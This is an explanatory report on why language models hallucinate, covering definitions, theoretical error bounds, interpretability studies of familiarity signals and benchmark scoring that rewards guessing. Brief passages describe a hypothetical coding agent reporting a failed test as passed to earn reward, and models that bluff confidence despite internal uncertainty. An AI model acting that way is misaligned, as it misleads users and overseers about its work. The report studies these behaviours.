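# Language model hallucinations as an obstacle to factual reliability and to AGI

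## What hallucination means and what the dispute is about

A large language model is a computer program that produces text piece by piece, using statistical patterns from a very large body of writing. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. A hallucination is a plausible false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues report that on 11 November 2025 they asked three popular chatbots what "PGGB" stands for. ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude described an investment fund that trades on the New York Stock Exchange, and the Chinese system DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three were wrong. One organisation with those initials is the Production Guild of Great Britain. None of the chatbots asked for more context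 or answered "I don't know".

People draw different conclusions from answers like these. Some hold that such systems should not be used for serious factual work, or that they will not lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches human intelligence in every area. Others reply that people make things up too.

### How a language model is made and how it answers

Developers begin with pretraining. They take a network of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and a huge collection of text. For each stretch of text the network computes a probability for every word that might come next, and an automatic procedure then adjusts the parameters so that the word that really did come next gets a higher probability. (Models actually work with "tokens", which are words or fragments of words.) The probability of a whole passage is the product of these steps:

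p(w₁ … wₙ) = p(w₁) × p(w₂ | w₁) × … × p(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁)

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) points out that the text used in pretraining isn't labeled "true" or "false". Pretraining teaches a model to produce text that resembles its training text. Because much of the training text is true, a pretrained model gets a great deal right.

Next, in post-training, developers train the model further on example dialogues and on ratings of its answers, so that it responds to questions instead of continuing them, and often so that it states fewer falsehoods. After that the parameters normally stay fixed. To answer a question, the model computes probabilities for the next word, picks one of the likelier candidates, adds it to the text and repeats. The choice is partly random, so the same question can get different answers. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues,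 2025) reports that DeepSeek-V3, asked three times for Adam Kalai's birthday and told to answer only if it knew, gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, although his birthday is in autumn.

A model's context is the text it has in front of it when it answers, including the question and any documents. In closed-book use, the context holds only the question, so the facts in the answer have to come from the model's parameters, which store facts much less reliably than a database does. In open-book use, the model also has documents or a search tool. Retrieval means finding relevant documents and placing them in the context before the model answers.

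A model can also abstain, which means declining to answer. OpenAI reported results for two of its smaller 2025 models on SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, abstained on 1% of the questions, got 24% right and got 75% wrong. The newer one, gpt-5-thinking-mini, abstained on 52%, got 22% right and got 26% wrong. Coverage, the share of questions a system answers, was thus 99% for the older model and 48% for the newer. Of the questions it answered, the older model got about 76% wrong, and the newer about 54%. Counting only correct answers makes the two models look nearly equal.

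Whether a model should guess depends on the penalty for being wrong. Suppose a right answer gains 1 point, a wrong one loses L points and an abstention scores zero. An answer with probability p of being right then earns p − L(1 − p) points on average, which is positive only when p is above L/(1 + L). This answering threshold is 50% when L is 1 and 90% when L is 9. Kalai and colleagues illustrate how the harm from errors varies by contrasting an invented acronym, which does little damage, with an invented weight limit for an elevator.

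A threshold is useful only if the system's confidence is meaningful. The relevant property is calibration, the agreement between how confident a system is and how often it is right. When a calibrated weather forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain, for example, it rains about 30% of the time. A system can be calibrated without knowing much. In a town where it rains on three days in ten, a forecaster who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide whether to carry an umbrella.

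### Factuality, faithfulness and neighboring errors

Researchers first used "hallucination" more narrowly than they do now. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) traces the term to machine translation, where it meant a translation unrelated to the source text, and then to automatic summarization, where it covered any passage that the source did not support, even a true one. The *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) treated faithfulness to the source as the opposite of hallucination and used "factuality" for agreement with the world. Researchers later extended "hallucination" to false statements in general. Surveys such as *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2023) and *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) now divide hallucinations into false statements and departures from the source.

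A factuality error contradicts facts about the world. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a model names Haruki Murakami as the winner of the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature, which went to Jon Fosse. A faithfulness error contradicts the documents the model was given or is not supported by them. In another of their examples, a model is given a news article in which a company, TechCorp, reports revenue of $2.1 billion, below the $2.3 billion analysts expected, and writes in its summary that TechCorp exceeded expectations. A reader can catch that mistake with the article alone.

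An answer can be faithful to its source and still be false. *New sources of inaccuracy?* (Shao, 2025) recounts how, in February 2025, Google's AI Overview cited an April Fool's story about "microscopic bees powering computers" as fact. The story did contain the claim. A summary can also be true but unfaithful, if it adds a correct detail that appears nowhere in the original. Sometimes specialists would disagree about whether the same answer is a hallucination. Liu and colleagues imagine a model that has a passage placing Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street. Asked where Holmes lives, the model answers that he is fictional and has no real address. Someone who works on summarization might call this a hallucination, but someone who works on general question answering might not.

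Their remedy is to have the evaluator specify, before counting anything, a reference (the article, a database, the real world), what part of it the model can see, and which source takes precedence when sources conflict. An output counts as a hallucination if at least one of its claims is false under those choices. Claims that the reference cannot settle count as unknown. The older summarization standard is stricter, since it counts unsupported claims as errors even if nobody can show them to be false.

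Some other failures look similar from the outside:

- Lying requires an intent to deceive. A coding agent that has the record of a failed test in its context, and reports a pass because reports of success earn reward, would come closer to lying than to hallucinating.
- Outdated knowledge was once correct. A model whose training text ends in early 2023 may name Annie Ernaux, the 2022 laureate, as the latest winner of the literature prize. That contradicts the world, so it is a factuality error, but the model has invented nothing.
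- Faulty reasoning goes wrong in working out an answer from material that is already there. Asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials. The answer is 1.

Researchers disagree about which errors count as hallucinations. Kalai and colleagues include the letter-counting mistake because it contradicts the user's own prompt. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, think it unhelpful to group arbitrary invention with systematic failures of reasoning, lies told in pursuit of reward, and misconceptions learned from bad training data. Cossio (2025), in *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models*, counts errors of time and logic as hallucinations but gives them their own categories.

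The hardest case to classify is bluffing, where a model has some internal sign of uncertainty but has learned to sound confident anyway. Liu and colleagues exclude it because they reserve "hallucination" for a wrong picture of the world. Kalai and colleagues treat it as close to the central case, comparing models to students who bluff on a written exam. Someone reading the answer usually cannot tell whether the model was bluffing or had a wrong picture of the world, which is a good practical reason to define the error by the model's output and treat its cause separately.

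Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, want a stricter rule on confidence, under which a wrong answer that follows "I am not sure but maybe…" is expressed uncertainty and not a hallucination, because the reader has been warned. They audited 91 papers with "hallucination" in the title from five major conferences and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. Of 24 first authors they surveyed, 23 agreed that researchers should separate hallucination from uncertainty, but only 4 had done so in their own work. Two published "hallucination rates" may therefore measure different things.

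### The argument over the word

In psychiatry, a hallucination is a sensory experience without an external stimulus. Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023), in *Hallucination or Confabulation?*, object that language models have no senses and that the term suggests perception and even consciousness. They prefer "confabulation", the production of a false memory with no intent to deceive, which likens a model to a memory that fills its own gaps. Clinicians see confabulation mostly in people with severe memory impairment, such as those with dementia or Korsakoff's syndrome, and these patients typically believe what they are saying, according to *Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?*

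"Confabulation" has incompatible technical meanings, even in two papers that share an author, Yarin Gal of Oxford. Farquhar and colleagues use it for answers that are wrong and arbitrary, so that rerunning the question can change them. For example, when asked for the molecular target of the cancer drug sotorasib, a model sometimes gives the right protein variant (KRAS G12C) and sometimes a wrong one (G12D). Kim and colleagues use it for errors that no rewording or rerun corrects. They would call the sotorasib mistake a "semantic illusion", after the way people answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, although they know it was Noah.

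The philosophers Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater argued in 2024 that the right word is "bullshit" in Harry Frankfurt's sense, meaning speech produced with indifference to whether it is true. This differs from lying, which requires keeping track of the truth in order to hide it. They argue that a language model exists to produce text that reads as if a person had written it, so it is indifferent to truth even when its output is correct. They are confident about this "soft" version of the claim and more tentative about a "hard" version, on which the system also misleads people about its aims.

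The choice of word affects which remedies look promising. If a model misperceives, better inputs should help. If it fills gaps in memory, one would supply the missing knowledge or train it to abstain. The bullshit account suggests that neither remedy addresses the underlying problem, which is that producing truth was never the goal. This account fits pretraining rather well but the finished product less well, since post-training can reward correct answers, and Kalai and colleagues cite evidence that a model's internal activity carries information about whether its answers are accurate. Hicks, Humphries and Slater could fairly respond that a model can carry information about the truth without caring about it. The term "hallucination" is now established, and Liu and colleagues are probably right that trying to ban it is unrealistic.

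### Three claims and what would test them

The first claim, which this report calls the unfitness claim, is that language models fabricate so often and so convincingly that people should not rely on them for factual work where a false statement can do serious harm. Cossio defends a strong form of this claim, that a model cannot make safety-critical decisions without external safeguards, reference databases or human control. Shao lists harms that have already occurred, including invented passages in medical transcripts from OpenAI's speech-to-text system, Whisper, and invented citations in legal filings. Such incidents prove that the danger is real, but they cannot show how common it is without a count of how often the models were used.

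Better evidence that a system is unfit for a job would be a high error rate in its answers to questions typical of that job, measured on the complete system with retrieval switched on. The evidence would be stronger if trained reviewers missed the errors, or if finding them took as long as doing the work by hand. The claim would be weaker if a system kept its errors below what the profession already tolerates while still answering enough questions to be useful. The verdict could also depend on the task, such as giving a drug dose or drafting a reading list, and on whether a person checks every citation.

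The claim that hallucination is an obstacle to AGI has a present and a future version. In the present version, a system that confidently makes things up is not generally intelligent, whatever else it can do. Whether that is true depends partly on how one defines AGI. The claim gains support if fabrication stops models from completing tasks that the definition requires and that competent people do reliably. It loses support if models complete those tasks anyway, perhaps by checking their own work.

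The future version is that systems built this way will never become AGI, because fabrication comes from how they are made. Shao supplies one premise, that hallucinations will persist as long as next-word prediction remains the core mechanism. OpenAI says they are not inevitable, because a model can abstain when uncertain. The future version would gain support if error rates stopped falling while models improved in other respects, especially if the errors persisted when the answer was in the context. Error rates that fell steadily without models answering a smaller share of questions would count against it. Even if error rates never fell below some level, someone would still have to show that general intelligence cannot coexist with that many errors.

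Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has given the best-known version of the human-error reply. At a press briefing in May 2025, he suggested that models "probably hallucinate less than humans, but they hallucinate in more surprising ways", according to BusinessGhana's *AI models hallucinate less than humans*. He was arguing that hallucinations do not limit Anthropic's path to AGI. At another event that month, he said that if hallucinating means confidently saying something wrong, "humans do that a lot". Business Today's *Anthropic CEO says AI hallucinates less than humans now* (2025) adds that he cited internal tests in which Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 beat people on structured factual quizzes.

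The reply conflates a claim about how often models and people make errors with a claim about whether their errors are of the same kind. A test of the rates would give people and models the same questions, documents and freedom to abstain, then compare errors among the answers each chose to give. For high-stakes work, the people should be the professionals who would otherwise do the job, with their usual time and reference books, because a model that makes fewer errors than quiz-takers may still make more than pharmacists. A test of the kind would examine whether the errors arise under similar conditions and whether warnings, or a second look at the source, correct them equally well. Amodei's qualification about surprise matters because an editor or a senior doctor has learned where junior colleagues tend to slip. If a model's errors turn up in other places, their usual checks will miss more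 of them even at the same overall rate.

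## Why language models state false things confidently

Kalai and colleagues give the most developed explanation of hallucination, released as a preprint in September 2025 and published in *Nature* in May 2026. They argue that pretraining produces a model that fills gaps in its knowledge with plausible inventions, and that the tests developers use afterwards reward guessing over admitting ignorance. Three of the four authors work or worked at OpenAI, and their conclusion that better grading can fix much of the problem suits the company. But the argument about pretraining is mathematical, and anyone can check the proofs.

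### Why writing true statements is harder than recognizing them

Language models repeat misconceptions they pick up from false text in their training data. Kalai and colleagues prove that models would still make errors if the training text were flawless.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" begins with a task that looks easier than writing, which is judging whether a statement is valid. The paper divides all the plausible statements of some kind, such as claims about people's birthdays, into a set V of valid statements and a set E of errors. Half the test items are valid statements drawn from the training text, and the other half are picked at random from E.

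Any language model can take this test, because it assigns a probability to every statement. Count the model as accepting a statement if it gives the statement a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors, and as rejecting it otherwise. The theorem is that a model which sorts badly must also write badly:

error rate in generated text ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ

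The term |V|/|E| is small whenever there are many more ways to be wrong than right. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration.

The factor of two comes from comparing a mistake's share of the test with its share of the model's writing. If the model accepts a false statement, that statement makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, because the errors share half the test equally. The model writes it with a probability above 1/|E|, which is more than twice as much. If the model instead rejects some true statements, their share of the test is half their share of the training text. In a calibrated model's writing, statements with a probability of at most 1/|E| take up about the same share as these true statements do in the training text. Falsehoods make up nearly all of that share, because there are few rejected true statements and each has a probability of at most 1/|E|.

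For example, suppose a model has no information about someone's birthday and gives each of 365 dates a probability of 1/365. This is just under the cutoff of 1/364, so the model rejects every date, including the right one, and therefore misclassifies half the test. The theorem then guarantees an error rate of at least 1 − 1/364, or about 99.7%. The model's actual error rate when it guesses is 364/365, which is also about 99.7%.

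Large models almost never misspell words because spelling follows patterns that separate valid text from invalid, whereas birthdays follow no pattern. Kalai and colleagues compare the difference to training an image classifier on photographs of pets. The classifier can learn to label each photograph "cat" or "dog", but no algorithm could learn to label it with the pet's date of birth.

The miscalibration term, δ, measures calibration in a weaker sense than the one used for weather forecasters. It is the difference between two shares: the share of the training text made up of statements to which the model gives a probability above the cutoff, and the share of the model's own output made up of those same statements. Pretraining pushes δ toward zero because, if the model wrote such statements too rarely, scaling up their probabilities would make it a better predictor of the training text.

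*Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them* (Horokh and Rizzo, 2026), a set of notes on a lecture Kalai gave at MIT, describes several models that never make errors. A model that answers "I don't know" to everything is never wrong, but its miscalibration, δ, is close to 1 because real text contains much else. A perfect copy of the distribution behind the training text is both calibrated and free of errors, but building one would take a prohibitive amount of data. A model that only recites its training examples also makes no errors, but it is miscalibrated because it never produces true statements it hasn't seen.

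So the theorem constrains pretrained models much more than finished products. OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, reproduced in the 2025 preprint by Kalai and colleagues, show good calibration after pretraining and worse calibration after reinforcement learning, a form of post-training that rewards preferred answers. Kalai and colleagues think a well-behaved finished model should have a large δ, since it declines to answer where ordinary text would supply a date. Such a model can still be calibrated in the everyday sense, with its stated confidence matching how often it is right.

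The proof does not depend on models writing one word at a time, so the same bound would apply to a system that learned to imitate whole documents by some other method. On this account, hallucinations come from fitting a distribution of text to a finite sample. This weakens Shao's premise that they will last as long as next-word prediction is the core mechanism.

### Facts that appear only once

Calculating a number from the theorem requires knowing how many questions concern facts that the training text never covered. Alan Turing devised a way to estimate this kind of quantity. If a naturalist nets 1,000 butterflies, and 200 of them belong to species caught only once, Turing's method estimates that the chance of the next butterfly belonging to a species not yet caught is 200/1,000, or about 20%.

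The equivalent for training text is the singleton rate, the share of training examples whose fact appears exactly once. Kalai and colleagues apply it to a simplified world in which every question has one correct answer, chosen at random, so that no fact offers a clue to any other. "I don't know" also counts as valid. In this world, whatever learning algorithm the developers use, the following holds with at least 99% probability:

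error rate ≥ s − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here s is the singleton rate, m is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question, and N is the number of training examples. The proof by Kalai and colleagues uses the fact that the answers to unseen questions had no influence on the training data. It can therefore treat those answers as if they were picked after training finished, and no algorithm can do better than chance on answers that haven't been picked yet.

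Suppose that 20% of birthday facts appear once and that each person has 364 wrong birthdays. The term 2/m takes off 0.5 percentage points. With ten million training examples, the sampling term is (35 + 6 × 16.1)/3,162, or 4.2 points. That leaves a guaranteed error rate of about 15%, less any miscalibration. The guarantee depends heavily on the amount of data:

| Training examples | Sampling correction | Minimum error rate when δ = 0 |
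|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 11.8 points | 7.7% |
| 10 million | 4.2 points | 15.3% |
| 1 billion | 0.5 points | 18.9% |

With 100,000 examples, the correction exceeds 20 points, so the formula guarantees no minimum error rate. There is also a matching upper bound for an algorithm that memorizes every answer it has seen and guesses evenly on the rest. This algorithm is perfectly calibrated, and with ten million examples its error rate is at most 20.4%. The common summary that 20% singletons mean at least 20% errors is therefore a fair approximation for very large training sets.

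The singletons, facts that appear once in the training text, are used only to estimate how many questions concern facts the model never saw. This doesn't imply that models get the singletons wrong, and a model could remember every one. The bound also assumes that people ask about things as often as the training text mentions them. Someone who asks mostly about celebrities should therefore see fewer errors than the formula suggests, and a genealogist should see more. National capitals all appear many times, so their singleton rate is roughly zero and the formula gives no useful bound on errors.

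The prediction has some experimental support. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) cites simulations by Miao and Kearns. Changing the amount of novelty in the training set changed the hallucination rate as Kalai and Vempala's earlier version of the theorem predicted. Experimenters know the singleton rate in a simulation, but to check the prediction on a commercial model, they would first have to count the facts in its training data.

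More training data may or may not reduce hallucinations. *Innovation* (2026) points out that one form of the Kalai–Vempala bound no longer sets a minimum hallucination rate once the training set is large enough, which might suggest that developers could solve the problem by collecting more data. A larger collection does repeat many facts that a smaller one mentions once, but it also adds new obituaries and town meeting minutes, each with details that appear nowhere else.

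### Invented references and the limits of memory

This explanation doesn't account well for invented references to books and articles, which are among the best-known hallucinations. Authors want people to find their work, so a real paper tends to appear on a personal web page, in a CV, on a publication server and in the reference lists of later papers. The singleton rate for references should therefore be low.

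This is consistent with the theorem, which only sets a minimum for errors, but it means that singletons can't be the whole explanation. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the cause here is poor representation, meaning that a neural network stores titles and authors less reliably than a database built from the same text would. Statisticians call this approximation error, and more examples may not fix it. An extreme case is the trigram model, common in the 1980s and 1990s, which predicted each word from the two before it. Given "She lost it and was completely out of" and the same sentence beginning with "He", the model uses only "out of" both times. It makes the same prediction whether "her mind" or "his mind" should follow, so it errs at least half the time, however much text it was trained on.

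The letter-counting mistake has a similar cause. DeepSeek-V3 receives "DEEPSEEK" as a few chunks, roughly D, EEP, SEE and K, rather than as individual letters. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before answering, spells the word letter by letter and gets the count right.

For references, "poor representation" explains little. *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (Guo and Li, 2026) offers a possible mechanism. It treats remembering patternless facts as a membership test, in which a system with limited memory must score each claim by whether it belongs to the set of true ones. Engineers have long used Bloom filters for such tests, which save memory by accepting a few items that were never in the set. Guo and Li prove that something similar holds for a model with limited capacity, even with perfect training data. When true claims are rare among plausible ones, the most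 efficient use of memory is to give some false claims high confidence rather than to forget some facts and abstain on them.

If that result carries over to real models, it would explain why they are confident as well as wrong, because a false title can score as highly as a real one. The setting is idealized, although Guo and Li also report experiments on real-world data. The result concerns facts stored in a model's parameters, so a system that looks up references can avoid the problem.

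In their preprint, Kalai and colleagues also list several more ordinary causes: errors copied from the training text, questions that no computer could answer in a reasonable time, and prompts unlike anything in training. For example, a trick question asking whether a pound of lead weighs more than a pound of feathers may be rare in the training text, and some models may get it wrong.

### Why the usual tests reward guessing

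Post-training could in principle teach a model to say "I don't know" when pretraining hasn't taught it the answer. Kalai and colleagues think it doesn't do this enough because most tests give one point for a right answer and zero for either a wrong answer or an abstention. However unsure the model is, some answer has a better expected score than abstaining. A guess at a birthday, for example, has a 1 in 365 chance of earning the point.

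"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examines ten widely used tests, including the programming test SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. Nine give no credit for "I don't know". The exception is WildBench, in which another language model rates replies to real users on a ten-point scale. Even there, "I don't know" would probably get a 3 or 4 for being unhelpful, while the instructions allow a 5 or 6 for a fair answer that contains some hallucinations.

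The SimpleQA comparison of two small OpenAI models shows how much the scoring matters. For the *Nature* paper, Kalai and colleagues ran it again and got somewhat different figures from the ones OpenAI had published in 2025:

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Score if an error costs 0 | Score if an error costs 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | 20.6 | −56.2 |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | 16.0 | −4.8 |

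o4-mini's accuracy is 4.6 points higher than the other model's, but its error rate is 56 points higher. The ranking reverses if the penalty for an error is more than 4.6/56, or about a twelfth, of the credit for a correct answer. It is hard to think of serious factual work in which a confident falsehood should be penalized less than that.

GPT-5-mini answered nearly every question when it was told that only correct answers would count. Without that instruction, it had declined to answer about 62% of them. Attempting those questions raised its accuracy by only about 6 points, to 21.8%, slightly above o4-mini's, while its error rate rose to 76.7%. Roughly one in eleven of the extra guesses was right, but a test that counts only correct answers still rewards such guessing.

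The answering threshold, t = L/(1 + L), gives the general rule: when an error costs L points, guess only if the probability p of being right is above t. When errors cost nothing, t is zero and one should always guess. A penalty of 1, which Anthropic has used in a net score, puts t at 50%. A penalty of 3 puts it at 75%. (The preprint misprints that last penalty as 2.)

Rewarding abstention instead of penalizing errors produces the same threshold. If a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns t and a wrong answer earns 0, then answering earns p on average and is better than abstaining only when p is above t. Subtracting t from each score and dividing by 1 − t converts this scheme into the penalty scheme, with L = t/(1 − t). On a one-point question, giving 75% credit for a blank therefore creates the same incentive as deducting three points for a wrong answer.

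The incentive argument is persuasive, but the evidence for it is indirect. Nobody has compared two otherwise identical frontier models, one selected using tests that only mark answers right or wrong and the other using tests that penalize errors. Developers can also resist the incentive, as OpenAI did when it released GPT-5-mini, which abstained on most of SimpleQA, and accepted the lower accuracy. Changing the scoring may not be enough either. In the *Nature* paper's main experiment, four frontier models were told they would lose 3 or 9 points for an error and still scored below zero, so they would have done better by never answering. Either they estimated their chances of being right poorly, or they didn't use those estimates when deciding whether to answer.

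### What happens inside a model when it meets a familiar name

Researchers can look for the cause of a guess inside the network. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) used a sparse autoencoder to study Gemma 2, a family of small models from Google. A sparse autoencoder breaks the network's internal activity into many separate signals, most of them inactive at any moment, and researchers then work out what activates each one.

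They asked the model for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an item as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got them all wrong, and discarded the rest. Across all four categories, some signals fired almost only on known names and others almost only on unknown ones. The Beatles song "Yellow Submarine" set off a "known" signal, and "Turquoise Submarine" set off an "unknown" one.

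Next they changed the signals and gave the model 100 questions about unknown names. Strengthening the "unknown" signal made the smaller Gemma model decline nearly every time. Removing that signal made refusals much rarer. When asked about Wilson Brown, a basketball player who doesn't exist, the unaltered model declined, but strengthening the "known" signal made the model invent an answer. This is better evidence than a correlation, because changing the signal changed the behavior. The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma model.

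The signals were found in the pretrained version of Gemma, but they controlled refusals in the chat version. Post-training seems to have linked refusal to a familiarity signal the model already had. The "unknown" signal works partly by reducing attention to the name in some components of the network that extract facts about it.

Claude 3.5 Haiku, an older and smaller Anthropic model, appears to work in a related way. It declines by default because a group of "can't answer" signals is active whenever a user asks it something, and recognizing a familiar name suppresses those signals. The model answers when asked what sport Michael Jordan plays but declines when asked about Michael Batkin, an invented name. When researchers switched on the recognition signals for Batkin, the model named a sport, apparently at random.

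The mechanism misfires when a name is familiar but the requested fact is missing. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous paper on image recognition that he didn't write. His name had partly activated the recognition signals, which held back the refusal, so the model gave the sort of paper he might have written. Suppressing these signals strongly enough made the model decline, as it did without any intervention for a much less famous researcher. This may partly explain invented references, since people tend to ask for papers by authors whose names appear often in the training text. However, this is one case in one model, and the interventions were far stronger than the signals' natural levels.

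*Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (Brzezinka, 2026) is a larger test of the gap between familiarity and knowledge, using four small Polish models. Brzezinka asked them about athletes, cities, writers and musicians, with 42 famous, 42 obscure and 42 invented names in each category. Even in the smallest model, the network's activity before the first word of the answer separated famous names from invented ones in at least 95% of pairs. But the smallest model described none of the 42 famous athletes correctly five times out of five, and the largest described only 19. With a more lenient grader, the range was 6 to 33. In a typical mistake, a model correctly identified the footballer Robert Lewandowski but credited him with a world championship he never won.

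The models hardly ever used their internal warning signal. Out of 2,520 answers about athletes, two were refusals and one was hedged. Developers have gotten larger models, such as GPT-5-mini, to abstain more often, but the Polish models show that a usable internal warning doesn't lead to abstention by itself.

Familiarity is also only one of the things that lead a model to invent an answer. Another is a strong association between a person and a particular award, institution or field, which can override the decisive detail in a question. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) tested models on 2,925 questions about pairs of scientists and found that such associations misled them. In every model setting, errors were less common when the wrong candidate was the more famous one. For one Claude setting, they fell from 34% to 17%. Association also fits an example from *Distributional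 Semantics Tracing* (2025), in which a prompt describes Elon Ganor, a technology entrepreneur and photo artist, and the model answers "Elon Musk". "Founded multiple technology companies" is the kind of description that training text attaches to Musk.

Models also invent answers more often for some kinds of fact than for others. *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested four models with questions about invented people and things, using 15 relations such as which instrument a musician plays. A relation is linear when roughly the same simple operation turns the model's representation of any subject into its representation of the answer. Such an operation produces an answer for an unknown subject as readily as for a known one. The more linear the relation, the more often the models invented an answer instead of declining, with correlations between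 0.58 and 0.84.

*H-Neurons* (2025) identifies individual units in the network whose activity predicts hallucination and traces them back to pretraining. Amplifying these units also made models more likely to accept false premises, follow harmful instructions and flatter users. This suggests that hallucination may be partly excessive compliance, in which the model gives an answer because it was asked for one. It is less certain that hallucination can be tied to particular units. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026) notes that the original study showed that its detector transferred between datasets but didn't measure whether the same units were identified each time.

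Models may also have a separate signal for doubt about a particular answer. Ferrando and colleagues found one in a chat version of Gemma that was active before the model replied. Given one question the model went on to answer correctly and one it got wrong, the signal could be used to tell which was which about 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The signal is useful, but a model that relied on it alone to decide when to abstain would withhold many correct answers and still make many errors.

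### Is hallucination inevitable?

*Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) offers a proof that no language model can avoid hallucinating. The proof depends heavily on the paper's definitions. A model is any computer program that always produces an output. The truth is a function that assigns exactly one correct output to every input, and some program can compute this function. The model learns only from examples of inputs with their correct outputs. It hallucinates if, at every stage of its training, it gives an incorrect output for at least one input.

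The proof uses diagonalization, the method Georg Cantor used to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. It starts with a numbered list of all the models in some collection, at every stage of training, and a numbered list of all possible questions. The truth is then defined so that the correct answer to question 1 differs from model 1's answer, the correct answer to question 2 differs from model 2's, and so on. Every model is therefore wrong at least once. To make every model wrong infinitely often, the correct answer to question 100 must differ from the answers of all the first 100 models, and the same rule applies to every other question number. The argument also works for any single model, even one that checks its own work, because such a model is still a program.

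Xu and colleagues' proof is sound, but it shows that every model fails on *some* possible truth, not that every model fails on the actual facts, which is what people want to know. They extend the result to the real world by saying that their formal world is part of it. That doesn't follow, because by their own assumption a program can compute the truth function, and that program makes no errors about it. The theorem shows that no single learner can succeed in every conceivable world, including worlds built specifically to defeat it.

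Their results on computational difficulty apply more directly. A program that runs in a reasonable time can't list every string of n letters from a two-letter alphabet once n is large, because there are 2ⁿ of them. A model asked to do this will fail if it tries, but it could decline instead.

Xu and colleagues write that a model may refuse any number of questions, and that one that refuses them all never hallucinates. But if it answers any question outside its training data, the answer is wrong in some formal world. They also say that the theorem doesn't apply to a system that gets information from outside its training examples, such as from a database or a search engine. They conclude that models without external aids shouldn't make safety-critical decisions automatically. Cossio's version of the unfitness claim is very close to this. Keeping such models away from these decisions may be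 good advice, but the theorem lends it little support, since the same proof would disqualify any computer program that learns from examples.

Kalai and colleagues reply in their preprint that hallucinations are inevitable only for pretrained models. Their counterexample is a system with a calculator and a database of questions and answers. It can give the chemical symbol for gold and add 3 and 8, and it answers "I don't know" to everything else, so it never hallucinates. Xu and colleagues could point to a formal world where 3 + 8 is not 11 and the calculator would be wrong, but nobody needs a system to be reliable in that world.

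The diagonal argument doesn't establish how often the errors would occur. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) addresses this question. A model could fail on infinitely many questions and still have a tiny error rate in use, for instance if all those questions are longer than anyone would ever type.

The result also depends on the task. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (Panigrahi and Wei, 2026) discusses a setting in which a program sees examples from an unknown language and must produce new valid strings. If the possible languages can be put in a numbered list, some program eventually stops making errors. But that program may choose any new valid string, while a user who asks for a drug dose needs the correct dose.

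| Result | Main assumptions | Conclusion | Outside its scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kalai and colleagues, singleton bound | Facts without patterns, flawless training text, small δ | Errors at roughly the singleton rate or above | Models that abstain much more than their training text does |
| Guo and Li | Facts without patterns, limited memory | The best use of memory gives some falsehoods high confidence | Facts stored outside the model |
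| Xu and colleagues | One correct output per input, learning only from examples | Every model fails infinitely often on some possible truth | Models that never answer unseen questions, and outside knowledge |
| Panigrahi and Wei | A numbered list of possible languages, any new valid string counts | Finitely many errors are enough | Answering a particular question |

None of these results shows that a system free to decline must state falsehoods about the actual world. The database with a calculator proves that zero errors are possible, but it answers almost nothing that people want to ask. A useful system has to decline selectively. OpenAI argues that this takes less ability than answering well. For example, a model with no ability in Māori can easily decline a question in Māori, while one with a little ability has to estimate whether its answer would be correct. That estimate was still hard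 for GPT-5-mini, a small model, which abstained on 63% of SimpleQA and was wrong on 57% of the questions it answered.

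## Testing what a model says from memory

A closed-book test is the simplest way to measure how often a model invents facts. The tester turns search off, asks a long list of short-answer questions, and counts how many the model answers correctly, answers incorrectly and declines to answer. Memory still matters when a model can search, because choosing what to search for takes some knowledge of the subject. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025), the launch announcement for one such test, gives the example of a question about "MCP". In software this usually means the Model Context Protocol, but a model without that knowledge may search for "Multi Client Persistence" instead.

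OpenAI's SimpleQA, released in 2024, is an earlier test of this kind. It measures accuracy, and also the share of attempted questions that a model gets right. Either number is easy to push up on its own. Guessing at everything raises the first, and answering only the safest questions raises the second. OpenAI therefore combined them in an F-score, their harmonic mean. With C correct answers and A attempts on N questions, it comes to

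F = 2C / (N + A)

An extra guess adds 1 to the bottom of this fraction and, if it is right, 2 to the top. Guessing therefore raises the expected score whenever the chance of being right is above F/2. Figures in the *Nature* paper by Kalai and colleagues give o4-mini an F-score of about 21% and the more cautious GPT-5-mini about 23%. But o4-mini would still gain from any guess with more than about a one-in-ten chance of being right.

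### How AA-Omniscience works

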